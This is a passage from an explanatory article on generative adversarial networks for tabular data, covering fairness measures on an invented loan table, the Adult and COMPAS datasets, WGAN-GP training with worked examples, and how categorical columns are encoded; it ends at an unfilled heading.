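# Generative adversarial networks for tabular data: WGAN-GP, FairGAN and other fairness-aware variants

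## Tabular records, generative adversarial networks and group fairness

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from real examples and then produces artificial ones of the same kind. The first GANs produced images. Later ones produce tables, such as census returns, loan applications or patient records, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. These tables often record unequal outcomes between men and women or between racial groups, and a GAN that reproduces a table accurately also reproduces the inequality. Since 2018 researchers have built GANs designed to reduce it. FairGAN does this with an extra network trained to distinguish the groups, and several others build on WGAN-GP, a GAN with a more stable training objective.

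### Synthetic tables

A synthetic table is a set of artificial rows with the statistical patterns of a real table. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Challagundla, Dorodchi and colleagues, 2025) describes making one as estimating the probability distribution behind the real rows and then drawing new rows from the estimate.

Privacy law is the most common reason for making a synthetic dataset. A hospital or bank that cannot share its records with outsiders under the European GDPR or the American HIPAA may be able to share a synthetic version. Other organisations have too little data, or too few examples of the cases that matter, such as fraud, and want a generator to supply more. Once the generator is trained, producing more rows takes little extra effort.

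A generator trained on customers in one country has no information about how customers in another differ, so Challagundla and colleagues insist on checking any benefit against real records held back from training. A synthetic table is also not necessarily private, because the generator can leak details of the people in its training data. The formal safeguard is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result. It requires adding noise while estimating the distribution or while sampling from it.

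Tables are hard to imitate because they mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation, some of which are rare, and because the value in one column often depends on several others. Some columns must also follow strict rules. For example, a post's date cannot be earlier than the date its author signed in. A synthetic table can match the distribution of each column and still break all of these dependencies and rules.

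### The original GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set out the original design. One network, the generator G, takes a list of random numbers z, known as noise, and turns it into an artificial record G(z). The other, the discriminator D, takes a record x, which may be real or generated, and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that the record is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

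V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average over real records in the first term and over random noise in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving real records probabilities near 1 and generated records probabilities near 0. It adjusts the generator to lower V, which the generator can affect only through the second term. That term falls as the discriminator gives generated records higher probabilities. In game theory this is a minimax problem, where the goal is to find the G that minimises the highest V any D can reach.

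Each round of training starts with a batch of real records and a batch of noise, which the generator turns into artificial records. The training program computes how V would change with each of the discriminator's parameters and adjusts them slightly to increase V. It then draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to decrease V. The generator never receives a real record and gets information about the data only through the discriminator's gradient, which is the direction in which a generated record would have to change to look more real.

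What the generator ends up minimising becomes clear if one holds it fixed and asks for the best possible discriminator. Suppose that a certain kind of record makes up a share p(x) of the real table and q(x) of the generated one. The discriminator then does best by maximising p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and the maximum lies at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If widowed farmers make up 6% of the real rows and 2% of the generated ones, the best estimate for a widowed farmer is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. Putting this formula back into V gives

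V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of p and q from their midpoint m = (p + q)/2, where the divergence of p from m is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) over all records, and likewise for q. The JSD is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. V therefore reaches its lowest value, −log 4 or about −1.386, only when the generated distribution equals the real one, at which point the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every record. The target is the whole joint distribution, including any link between sex and income, and V has no term that separates the patterns worth copying from the rest.

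This argument assumes a generator that can represent any distribution and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues say that the proofs do not apply to actual networks, where training adjusts a finite set of parameters. They also report that early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude output with near certainty, so log(1 − D(G(z))) flattens and the generator gets almost no gradient. They suggest training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and a stronger early gradient. A generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can also collapse, turning many noise inputs into the same record. Because the gradient has to pass through the generated record, the original GAN cannot produce discrete values such as occupations, which is a serious limitation for tables. To address the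 training problems, the Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic and the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another distance.

### Group fairness on a small table

Papers on fair GANs, starting with *FairGAN* (Xu and Zhang, 2018), divide a table's columns into three parts. S is the protected attribute, such as sex or race, with S=1 for the advantaged group and S=0 for the disadvantaged one. Y is the label that a classifier will learn to predict, with Y=1 for the favourable outcome. X is all the other columns.

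For example, a bank might have records of 200 loan applicants, 100 men (S=1) and 100 women (S=0). X is a single column that records whether the applicant works full-time or part-time, and Y=1 means a loan officer approved the loan.

| Applicants | Approved (Y=1) | Refused (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, full-time | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Men, part-time | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Women, full-time | 24 | 16 | 40 |
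| Women, part-time | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The parity gap is the difference in approval rates, P(Y=1|S=1) − P(Y=1|S=0), and statistical parity means the gap is zero. The officers approved 62 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the gap is 0.26. Papers also call the gap the risk difference, discrimination score or statistical parity difference.

Part of the 0.26 has nothing to do with working hours. Among full-time applicants the officers approved 70% of men and 60% of women, and among part-time applicants 30% and 20%. In this invented bank, where hours are the only other thing an officer knows, a ten-point difference at equal hours can only come from sex itself. That is disparate treatment. (In a real table, some column that nobody recorded might account for it.)

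The rest is disparate impact, which comes through other columns correlated with the protected attribute. If the officers had applied the women's approval rates to the men, they would have approved 60% of the 80 full-time men and 20% of the 20 part-time men, 52 in all. The gap would still be 0.16, because more of the men work full-time and full-time applicants are approved more often.

Disparate impact requires a correlation between X and S, and the balanced error rate measures how strong it is. This rate is the average of a classifier's error rates in the two groups when it predicts S from X. The best rule for the bank's table is to predict "man" for full-time applicants and "woman" for part-time ones. It is wrong for 20% of the men and 40% of the women, a balanced error rate of 0.30. A value of 0.5 would mean that this classifier predicted S no better than chance, but a more flexible one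 might still find information about S in X. Xu and Zhang therefore define this kind of fairness over every possible classifier, though they could test only one in their experiments, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary.

Now suppose that the bank trains a classifier to predict approval and leaves out the sex column as a precaution. Officers approved 80 of the 120 full-time applicants and 18 of the 80 part-time ones, so the most accurate rule is to approve every full-time applicant and refuse every part-time one. This rule matches the officers' decisions in 142 of 200 cases. It approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women, a parity gap of 0.40. We call this the classifier gap, the gap in the predictions of a classifier trained on the table. It is larger than the data gap, the gap in the table's own labels, which was 0.26, even though the classifier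 never used sex.

The data gap and the classifier gap can differ even more than this. In *TabFairGAN*, Rajabi and Garibay (2021) generated synthetic versions of COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants in Florida, with an average data gap of 0.009, compared with 0.258 in the real table. A decision tree trained on the synthetic versions still had a classifier gap of 0.208. Rajabi and Garibay attribute this to proxies in X, such as a column for the defendant's level of supervision, which correlated strongly with the label.

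Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label Y, both groups have the same chance of a favourable prediction. The bank's classifier approves 56 of the 62 men whom officers had approved (a true-positive rate of 0.90) and 24 of the 36 women whom they had approved (0.67). It also approves 24 of the 38 men whom officers had refused (a false-positive rate of 0.63) and 16 of the 64 women whom they had refused (0.25). *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the absolute differences between the groups' true-positive rates and false-positive rates to get a score between 0 and 2, which here is 0.62.

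Statistical parity and equalized odds can disagree. A classifier that reproduced all 200 of the officers' decisions would satisfy equalized odds perfectly but have a parity gap of 0.26. Which is the better test depends on how much one trusts the labels. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, consider parity attractive where past decisions were biased, and favor error-based measures where the labels are sound. FairGAN and TabFairGAN both aim at parity.

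### Three ways to test a synthetic table

Xu and Zhang trained and tested classifiers in three settings. In the real-to-real setting, a classifier learns from one half of the real table and predicts labels for the other half, which gives a baseline without synthetic data. In the synthetic-to-synthetic setting, the training and test rows both come from the generator. In the synthetic-to-real setting, also known as "train on synthetic, test on real", the classifier learns from generated rows and predicts labels for real ones.

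Only the last of these resembles actual use, because a bank that trains on synthetic applicants will lend to real ones. The synthetic-to-synthetic setting can be badly misleading, as the bank's table shows. Suppose a generator copies the hours and approval columns exactly but fills in the sex column by coin toss. On average, men and women in the synthetic table have equal approval rates, so the data gap is zero. A classifier trained on this table will again approve full-time applicants and refuse the rest. Because the coin toss also makes full-time work equally common among men and women on average, the classifier gap on synthetic rows is zero too. When the same classifier is applied to the real applicants, the gap returns to 0.40.

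Xu and Zhang built a nearly identical generator as a baseline, using the Adult census table. It was an ordinary GAN that learned X and Y and assigned sex at random in the right proportions. A linear support vector machine trained on its output had a parity gap of 0.0018 on synthetic rows and 0.1580 on real ones. The same classifier trained on real data had a gap of 0.1784. Random assignment therefore removed hardly any of the measured unfairness on real data, where it matters, despite removing almost all of it on synthetic data.

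### Adult and COMPAS

Most experiments with fair tabular GANs use Adult, also known as Census Income. According to UCI's *Adult* page, Barry Becker extracted it from 1994 US census data, keeping people over 16 with some income and working hours. It has 48,842 rows and 14 columns besides the label, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race and weekly hours. The label indicates whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the favourable outcome, and the protected attribute is usually sex. Le Quy and colleagues count 32,650 men and 16,192 women.

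Xu and Zhang give Adult's parity gap as 0.1989, while Rajabi and Garibay give 0.195. Missing values probably explain the difference. About 7% of the rows are incomplete, and many researchers drop them, which leaves 45,222. Zafar and colleagues counted 9,539 high earners among the 30,527 men in the complete rows and 1,669 among the 14,695 women. The rates are about 31.2% and 11.4%, and their difference matches Xu and Zhang's 0.1989. For the whole table, *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees, gives 0.1945. The discrepancy is small, but some papers report improvements that are not much larger.

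Sex is also easy to predict from the other columns in the Adult dataset, so deleting the sex column does little to hide it. Xu and Zhang's support vector machine predicted sex with a balanced error rate of 0.1538, almost certainly helped by a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife".

In Adult, only a quarter of the people in the complete rows earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is 75% accurate and has a parity gap of zero. Xu and Zhang's best classifier trained on real data was 85% accurate, ten percentage points above that baseline. A fair generator whose data yield 80% accuracy therefore loses about half of that gain.

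Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found Adult in 118 of the 558 fairness articles they surveyed, more than any other dataset. They criticise it because predicting income from census answers has little practical use, the $50,000 threshold is arbitrary, and both accuracy and measured fairness change considerably when the threshold moves. They are sceptical of sweeping real-world claims based on such experiments. Adult has remained popular despite this criticism, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes it as arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning.

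COMPAS, second in that survey with 81 articles, describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were scored in 2013 and 2014 by a risk-assessment program of the same name. The protected attribute is usually race. The label is usually whether police arrested the person again within two years, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who reoffends. Le Quy and colleagues list 7,214 rows, or 6,172 after cleaning, while Rajabi and Garibay used 16,267 records with the program's own risk score as the label. Because of such differences, COMPAS results from different papers are often not comparable.

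## How a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty is trained

The Wasserstein GAN keeps the two networks of the original design but trains them using the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed this change because the Jensen-Shannon divergence can stay constant while a generator improves. A few months later, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) added the gradient penalty. CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, uses the resulting loss.

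### Why the original objective can stall

Suppose a table has a single column, every real record has the value 0, and the generator always outputs θ. If θ is not 0, the midpoint distribution m has half its mass at 0 and half at θ, so the real distribution is twice m at 0 and the generated one is twice m at θ. Both Kullback-Leibler divergences from m are therefore log 2, and so is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero only when θ is 0.

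With a perfect discriminator, the quantity V that the generator minimises equals −log 4 plus twice this divergence. V is 0 whether θ is 100, 1 or 0.001, so it is flat, and its zero gradient can't guide the generator's updates. Training the discriminator further makes this worse, because it brings the generator's objective closer to the flat function. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point with two parallel lines in a plane, and argue that the problem is common when data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible records.

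### The Wasserstein distance and the critic

The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. A transport plan specifies how much mass moves from each point to each other point, and the work it takes is the sum of mass times distance over all the moves. In the example, all the mass has to move from θ to 0, so W = |θ|. The slope of W is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so the generator can always use the gradient to move θ toward 0.

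In the bank's table, 120 of the 200 applicants work full-time. If full-time is coded as 1 and part-time as 0, and a generator makes only half of its applicants full-time, the optimal plan moves 10% of the mass by a distance of 1, so W is 0.1. W depends on the units, so a column measured in dollars would dominate one measured in years unless they were rescaled first. W is also zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the parity gap is still part of the target.

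Searching through all transport plans is intractable for realistic data. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which gives the same number in another way:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

Here f assigns each record a score and must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two records may differ by at most the distance between the records. Moving a unit of mass therefore changes its score by at most the distance it travels, so the gap between the average real and generated scores cannot exceed the cost of any transport plan. By the theorem, the gap for the best f equals the lowest cost of any plan. In the bank example, f(x) = x achieves this, with average scores of 0.6 and 0.5. For real data at 0 and generated data at a positive θ, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives f(x) = −x, which scores the real data 0 and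 the generated data −θ. Without the Lipschitz condition, the gap would have no maximum, since doubling every score would double it.

The critic is a neural network D that stands in for f. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between the average scores, and adjusts the generator to raise the scores of the records it generates. If the critic is optimal, the generator's gradient equals the gradient of W, so it makes sense to train the critic thoroughly before each generator step.

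A critic's score is not the probability that a record is real. *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) gives an example in which the optimal critic scores some generated records higher than some real ones.

For tables, the most relevant benefit is in handling categories. Programs usually encode a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that full-time becomes (1, 0) and part-time (0, 1). A generator that outputs continuous numbers might produce (0.7, 0.3) instead. Gulrajani and colleagues note that an ordinary discriminator can quickly learn to reject everything that is not exactly 0 or 1, after which its gradients are meaningless. If the critic's slope is limited, its output has to change gradually between (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0), which gives the generator a direction in which to improve. They tested this on text, with each character encoded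 as a category, and got recognisable English with frequent spelling errors. They could not get comparable results with the standard GAN objective, but do not claim that doing so is impossible.

### Weight clipping and its two failures

It is difficult to keep a neural network 1-Lipschitz while training it. Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping, which resets any critic weight outside the range −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearest end of that range after every update. Bounding the weights guarantees that the critic's slope is bounded, though by some number K instead of 1, which only multiplies the distance by K. The researchers called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and worked reasonably well.

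Gulrajani and colleagues documented two failures of weight clipping, the first of which is that clipped critics are too simple. They trained critics on small artificial datasets, with the generator's output fixed as the real data plus random noise, and plotted the critics' scores. The clipped critics missed the finer structure of the data, and their weights piled up at the two ends of the permitted range. Petzka and colleagues later proved why this happens in a standard type of network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. An optimal critic has to reach the maximum permitted slope somewhere, but a clipped network can do so only if every weight after the first layer is at the upper limit and the weights in each column of the first layer are all at the same limit, upper or lower. Very few functions meet these conditions, and the optimal critic is almost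 never one of them.

Weight clipping can also make gradients explode or vanish. A gradient passes back through the critic one layer at a time, and each layer multiplies it by a factor that depends on the weights. Over 12 layers, a factor of 0.5 shrinks the gradient to about 1/4,000, and a factor of 2 makes it about 4,000 times larger. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 12-layer networks with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and in each case the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer.

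### The gradient penalty, line by line

A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz if and only if the norm of its gradient, which is its steepest slope, is at most 1 everywhere. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore left the weights alone and penalised the slope directly. The critic minimises

L = E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + λ_p · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms are the gap between the average scores with its sign reversed. The last is the gradient penalty, in which ∇D(x̂) is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the record x̂, and λ_p is the weight of the penalty. One round of training goes as follows:

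1. Draw a real record x, a noise vector z and a random number ε between 0 and 1.
2. Feed the noise to the generator to get an artificial record x̃ = G(z).
3. Mix the two into x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, a random point on the straight line between them.
4. Compute the loss for this pair, D(x̃) − D(x) + λ_p(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)², with λ_p = 10.
5. Do the same for every pair in the batch, average the losses, and adjust the critic's weights slightly to lower the average.
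6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until the critic has had five updates.
7. Draw a fresh batch of noise and adjust the generator's weights once to lower the average of −D(G(z)).

The rounds continue until the generator stops changing much. In tabular data, the mixed record x̂ is often impossible, such as an applicant who is 0.3 full-time and 0.7 part-time. This does no harm in itself, because the program uses x̂ only to measure the critic's slope, not as an example for the generator.

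The five critic updates keep the critic reasonably close to its optimum, where its gradient is most reliable. The penalty weight of 10 is an empirical choice that Gulrajani and colleagues used in all their experiments, from toy problems to large image networks. They trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

WGAN-GP also removes batch normalization from the critic. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using averages over the whole batch, so a record's score depends on the other records in the batch, but the penalty requires each score to depend on one record alone. The critic can use layer normalization instead, because it rescales within a single record. The generator can keep batch normalization.

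The penalty adds computation because it contains a gradient, and updating the critic requires differentiating that gradient. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that the program has to keep the intermediate results of the first gradient calculation to do this.

### One critic update with numbers

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a GAN small enough to work out by hand. All real records are at 0 and all generated records are at θ. The critic is D(x) = ψx, so its only weight, ψ, is also its slope at every point.

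Let θ = 2, ψ = −0.5 and λ_p = 10. With ε = 0.3, the mixed record is x̂ = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The critic scores the real record 0 and the generated one −1. The critic's gradient at 1.4 has norm 0.5, so the penalty is 10 × (0.5 − 1)² = 2.5. The loss is −1 − 0 + 2.5 = 1.5.

To update ψ, the program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to ψ. The generated score, 2ψ, contributes 2. The penalty, which is 10(ψ + 1)² for negative ψ, contributes 20(ψ + 1) = 10, so the derivative is 12. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, ψ moves from −0.5 to −0.5 − 0.01 × 12 = −0.62, and the loss falls from 1.5 to about 0.20.

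Four more updates bring ψ to about −0.90. The generator then takes one step on its loss, −D(θ), or 0.90θ. At the same learning rate, θ falls by 0.009 to 1.991, a small step towards the real data. With a fully trained discriminator and the original objective, θ would not have moved.

If the critic kept training with θ fixed at 2, it would stop where 2 + 20(ψ + 1) = 0, at ψ = −1.1, which is steeper than the Lipschitz condition allows. The score gap would be 2.2, and subtracting the penalty of 0.1 leaves 2.1, although the true Wasserstein distance is 2. Raising λ_p to 100 would reduce this estimate to 2.01.

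The overestimate is not limited to this example. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne and Nachman, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the penalised optimum always exceeds the Wasserstein distance if the two distributions differ, and that the excess shrinks no faster than 1/λ_p. The proof covers a version that penalises only slopes above 1. The paper shows that this version computes the cost of a different transport problem, in which the cost of a route rises as more mass uses it. It speculates that this congestion effect might help by discouraging the generator from concentrating its output in one place. WGAN-GP's name is therefore slightly misleading, but an exact distance matters less for training the generator than a useful direction in which to change its output.

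### Why the target is 1, and what the interpolated points miss

The Lipschitz condition requires a slope of at most 1, but the penalty also applies to slopes below 1. Gulrajani and colleagues justify this with a property of the optimal critic. If the optimal transport plan moves mass from a generated record y to a real record x, the optimal critic's scores for these two records differ by exactly the distance between them. Since the score cannot rise faster than 1 per unit of distance, it must rise at exactly that rate along the whole line from y to x. Wherever the critic is differentiable on this line, its gradient has norm 1.

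Petzka and colleagues found two gaps between this argument and the algorithm. The argument concerns pairs that the optimal transport plan matches, but the algorithm draws real and generated records independently, so most of its pairs are not matched. On the line between two unmatched records, the optimal critic's slope can be less than 1. The argument also assumes that the optimal critic is differentiable, which it may not be. For example, if the real data are at 0 and the generated data are split equally between −1 and 1, the optimal critic is 1 − |x|, which has a sharp peak at 0. A smooth network that approximates this peak must have zero slope at the top, so it incurs a penalty there.

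Checking only interpolated points also leaves most of the space unchecked. The duality theorem requires the Lipschitz condition to hold everywhere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, but a finite number of training steps can test it at only finitely many points. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, are most concerned about the region around the real data. Early in training, the generated records and many of the interpolated points are far from the real records, so the critic can violate the condition near the real records until the generator gets close to them, if it ever does.

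### The 2017 test on 200 architectures

The main evidence that WGAN-GP trains more reliably comes from images. Gulrajani and colleagues randomly drew 200 network architectures that differed in depth, width, activation functions and normalization. They trained each one on small ImageNet pictures with both the standard GAN objective and WGAN-GP. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score exceeded a threshold. This score is computed with an image classifier and measures how recognisable and varied the generated pictures are.

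| Score threshold | Only WGAN-GP succeeded | Only standard GAN succeeded | Both succeeded | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 88 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 5.0 | 147 | 0 | 42 | 11 |
| 7.0 | 104 | 1 | 5 | 90 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

At a threshold of 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. This large difference is not specific to this threshold. However, Gulrajani and colleagues say they designed the set to demonstrate a regime where their method succeeds, and that it is not representative of useful architectures. Each method also used its own recommended optimiser settings, with no tuning for individual architectures.

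The test measures reliability more than peak quality. When an architecture trained well with both objectives, the images were about equally good, and on another image dataset WGAN-GP took longer than a standard GAN to reach similar quality. The experiment did not involve tables. Its results are a reason to try WGAN-GP on them, particularly for someone who lacks the resources to search for a working architecture, but they do not establish that the resulting tables are any better.

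A second practical benefit is that the critic's loss tracks progress, since it estimates the distance between real and generated data. The loss becomes less reliable with too little data. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained on only 1,000 images of digits, the critic overfitted, and its loss on the training images diverged from its loss on held-out images. The same will probably happen with a small table, so it is useful to monitor the loss on held-out records too.

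### Variants of the penalty

**One-sided penalty.** Petzka and colleagues replace the penalty with max(0, ‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)², which is zero for any slope up to 1. This matches the Lipschitz condition and no longer penalizes a smooth critic for flattening out at a peak. On a two-dimensional spiral of points, the original penalty with λ_p = 10 produced neither a good critic nor a good generator, while the one-sided version worked with the same weight. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where raising λ_p from 10 to 200 lowered the Inception score from 7.84 to 7.47 with the original penalty and from 7.99 to 7.72 with the one-sided one. Gulrajani and colleagues had compared the two versions on 174 architectures and slightly favoured their own, which scored higher in 100 trials against 77. (These counts add up to 177, so at least one number is wrong.) The difference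 was not statistically significant, and they thought it likely that the one-sided penalty would do better in some settings.

**Consistency term.** Wei and colleagues keep the original penalty and add a second one near the real data. They pass each real record through the critic twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the critic's internal units each time. They treat the two results as scores for two slightly different records near the real one, and penalise the difference with a weight of 2. This raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.86 to 8.12. It also reduced overfitting when they trained on only 1,000 images, which might matter for small tables, though they did not test any.

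**Zero-centred penalties** address a different problem, instability when the generator is nearly right. In the example with one weight, the critic's slope is still close to −1 when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the critic's slope must change to +1. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP with a fixed number of critic steps never converges in this example. Penalising the squared slope on real or generated records, with a target of 0 instead of 1, makes training converge once it is close to the solution. In their two-dimensional experiments, this performed only slightly better than WGAN-GP.

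In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) apply zero-centred gradient penalties to both real and generated images, because training diverged when they penalised only the real ones. They combine these penalties with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. On a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, this combination reproduced all 1,000, while the same penalties with the classic GAN loss reproduced 693.

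*Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes CoWGAN, which is designed to avoid computing the extra gradients and tuning λ_p. The method looks for pairs of real and generated records whose scores differ by more than the distance between them. For each generated record y, it computes the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − D(x) over the real records x in the batch, and uses this in place of −D(y) in the score gap. If the gap shrinks, at least one pair's scores differ by too much, and the next update uses the smaller gap, which brings those scores closer together. A mirror-image test replaces the scores of the real records. For example, with real data at 0, generated data at 2 and a critic D(x) = −1.5x, the ordinary gap is 3 and the modified one is 2, so the test detects that the critic's slope is too steep.

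CoWGAN produced images of similar quality to WGAN-GP's and ran about six times faster. Most of the speed-up seems to come from needing one critic update per generator step instead of several, although Kwon and colleagues attribute it mainly to the missing gradient calculation. In their timings, 100 generator steps took 4.2 seconds with CoWGAN and 5 seconds with WGAN-GP when both methods updated the critic once per step.

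The 2017 loss is still used in its original form. *CANMentor* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions into the network that connects a car's electronic controls, uses this loss to train one of its generators.

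## How numerical and categorical columns are encoded and generated

Neural networks work on lists of numbers, so a GAN for tables needs rules for converting records into such lists and generated lists back into records. In the only experiment that directly compared the effects of these rules and the training loss, the choice of rules affected the results more. FairGAN takes its rules from medGAN, a 2017 GAN for patient records, while TabFairGAN uses a simpler variant of CTGAN's rules.

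### What makes tables hard

A table of 10,000 people might have columns for age, occupation, sex and yearly income. One row describes a 45-year-old woman who works in farming and earns $25,000.

The generator's last layer has to treat numerical and categorical columns differently. For numerical columns it often uses tanh, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. For categorical columns it can use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

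Many numerical columns also have several peaks. Suppose incomes cluster around $15,000 for part-time workers and $55,000 for full-time workers, and range from zero to $1 million. The simplest encoding, min-max scaling, maps the lowest value to −1 and the highest to 1. It puts the two peaks at −0.97 and −0.89, close together and near the flat end of tanh, where the generator gets little gradient. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, the paper that introduced CTGAN, found several peaks in 57 of the 123 continuous columns in eight real datasets. (This is Lei Xu, not the Depeng Xu of FairGAN.)

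Categorical values can show that a record was generated, as with the codes for full-time and part-time work earlier. If the occupations are clerical, sales and farming, a real farmer's occupation is encoded as exactly (0, 0, 1), while a softmax might produce (0.05, 0.10, 0.85).

A generator can easily miss rare categories. If only 100 of the 10,000 people farm, a generator that never produces a farmer still gets the occupations of the other 99% right, and the omission barely affects the discriminator's output. In the eight datasets, Xu and colleagues found that one value fills more than 90% of the rows in 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary tables, because their list of datasets shows that 928 of the 1,048 columns are black-and-white pixels from images of handwritten digits. At least 516 of the 636 must therefore be pixels.

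### Soft categories and Gumbel-softmax

Training needs a categorical output that changes slightly when the generator's probabilities change slightly. A category drawn at random and passed to the critic as a one-hot vector does not meet this requirement. Suppose the generator gives one record probabilities of 0.6 for clerical, 0.3 for sales and 0.1 for farming, and the draw produces clerical, encoded as (1, 0, 0). Raising the probability of farming from 0.10 to 0.11 would usually leave the vector and the critic's score unchanged, so the gradient would be zero. Occasionally the vector would jump to a different category, and the gradient is undefined at a jump.

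Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an older way of drawing a category. For each category i with probability π_i, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −log(−log u). It adds g_i to log π_i and picks the category with the largest sum. This selects every category with exactly its own probability. Picking the largest sum is still a jump, so Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax:

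y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to an exact category. If the three random terms are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, sales has the largest sum. With τ = 1 the output is (0.36, 0.54, 0.11), and with τ = 0.2 it is (0.12, 0.88, 0.00). A low temperature makes the output look more like a real record, but the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high τ and lower it during training, while CTGAN and TabFairGAN keep it at 0.2. After training, a program can take the largest entry as the category.

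A critic could still distinguish (0.12, 0.88, 0.00) from (0, 1, 0), so the gradient penalty remains useful.

### medGAN's decoder, which FairGAN borrows

In *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017) present medGAN, whose generator produces continuous values instead of discrete ones. medGAN first trains an autoencoder on the real records. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each record into a short list of continuous numbers and a decoder reconstructs the record from that list. The generator then produces such lists, and the decoder turns them into records for the discriminator to classify as real or generated. The gradient flows back through the decoder to the generator, and training adjusts both networks.

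For yes-or-no columns, medGAN's decoder ends in sigmoid functions, which give each entry a value between 0 and 1. Choi and colleagues tried rounding these values before passing them to the discriminator, but classifiers did better on data from the version without rounding. To discourage the generator from producing repetitive records, medGAN also appends the batch average to each record. If every generated patient has diabetes, the average for that column is 1, which helps the discriminator recognize the batch as generated.

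Separate sigmoids suit diagnoses, because a patient can have several at once. They suit occupations less well, since the decoder can output 0.9 for both clerical and farming. In *Generating Multi-Categorical Samples with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Camino, Hammerschmidt and State (2018) therefore gave each categorical column its own Gumbel-softmax, or a plain softmax when training with WGAN-GP. They trained classifiers on synthetic and on real data to predict each column from the others, then compared their accuracy. On US census records with 68 categorical columns, the mean squared difference in accuracy fell from 0.0172 for the original medGAN to 0.0001 for the modified one, though the original varied widely between runs. WGAN-GP with plain softmax did about equally well. On a simulated table with 100 columns, however, the modified medGAN had an error of 0.0131, against 0.0071 for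 the original, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the changes help on every dataset.

FairGAN uses medGAN's design. Depeng Xu and colleagues converted all columns of the Adult dataset, including the numerical ones, into one-hot vectors with 57 entries in total, and trained the autoencoder for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before starting the adversarial training. Because 57 entries are too few to give each age its own, they must have grouped ages into bands, so a decoded record has an age band instead of an exact age. FairGAN supplies sex to the generator as an input instead of generating it.

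### CTGAN's mode-specific normalization

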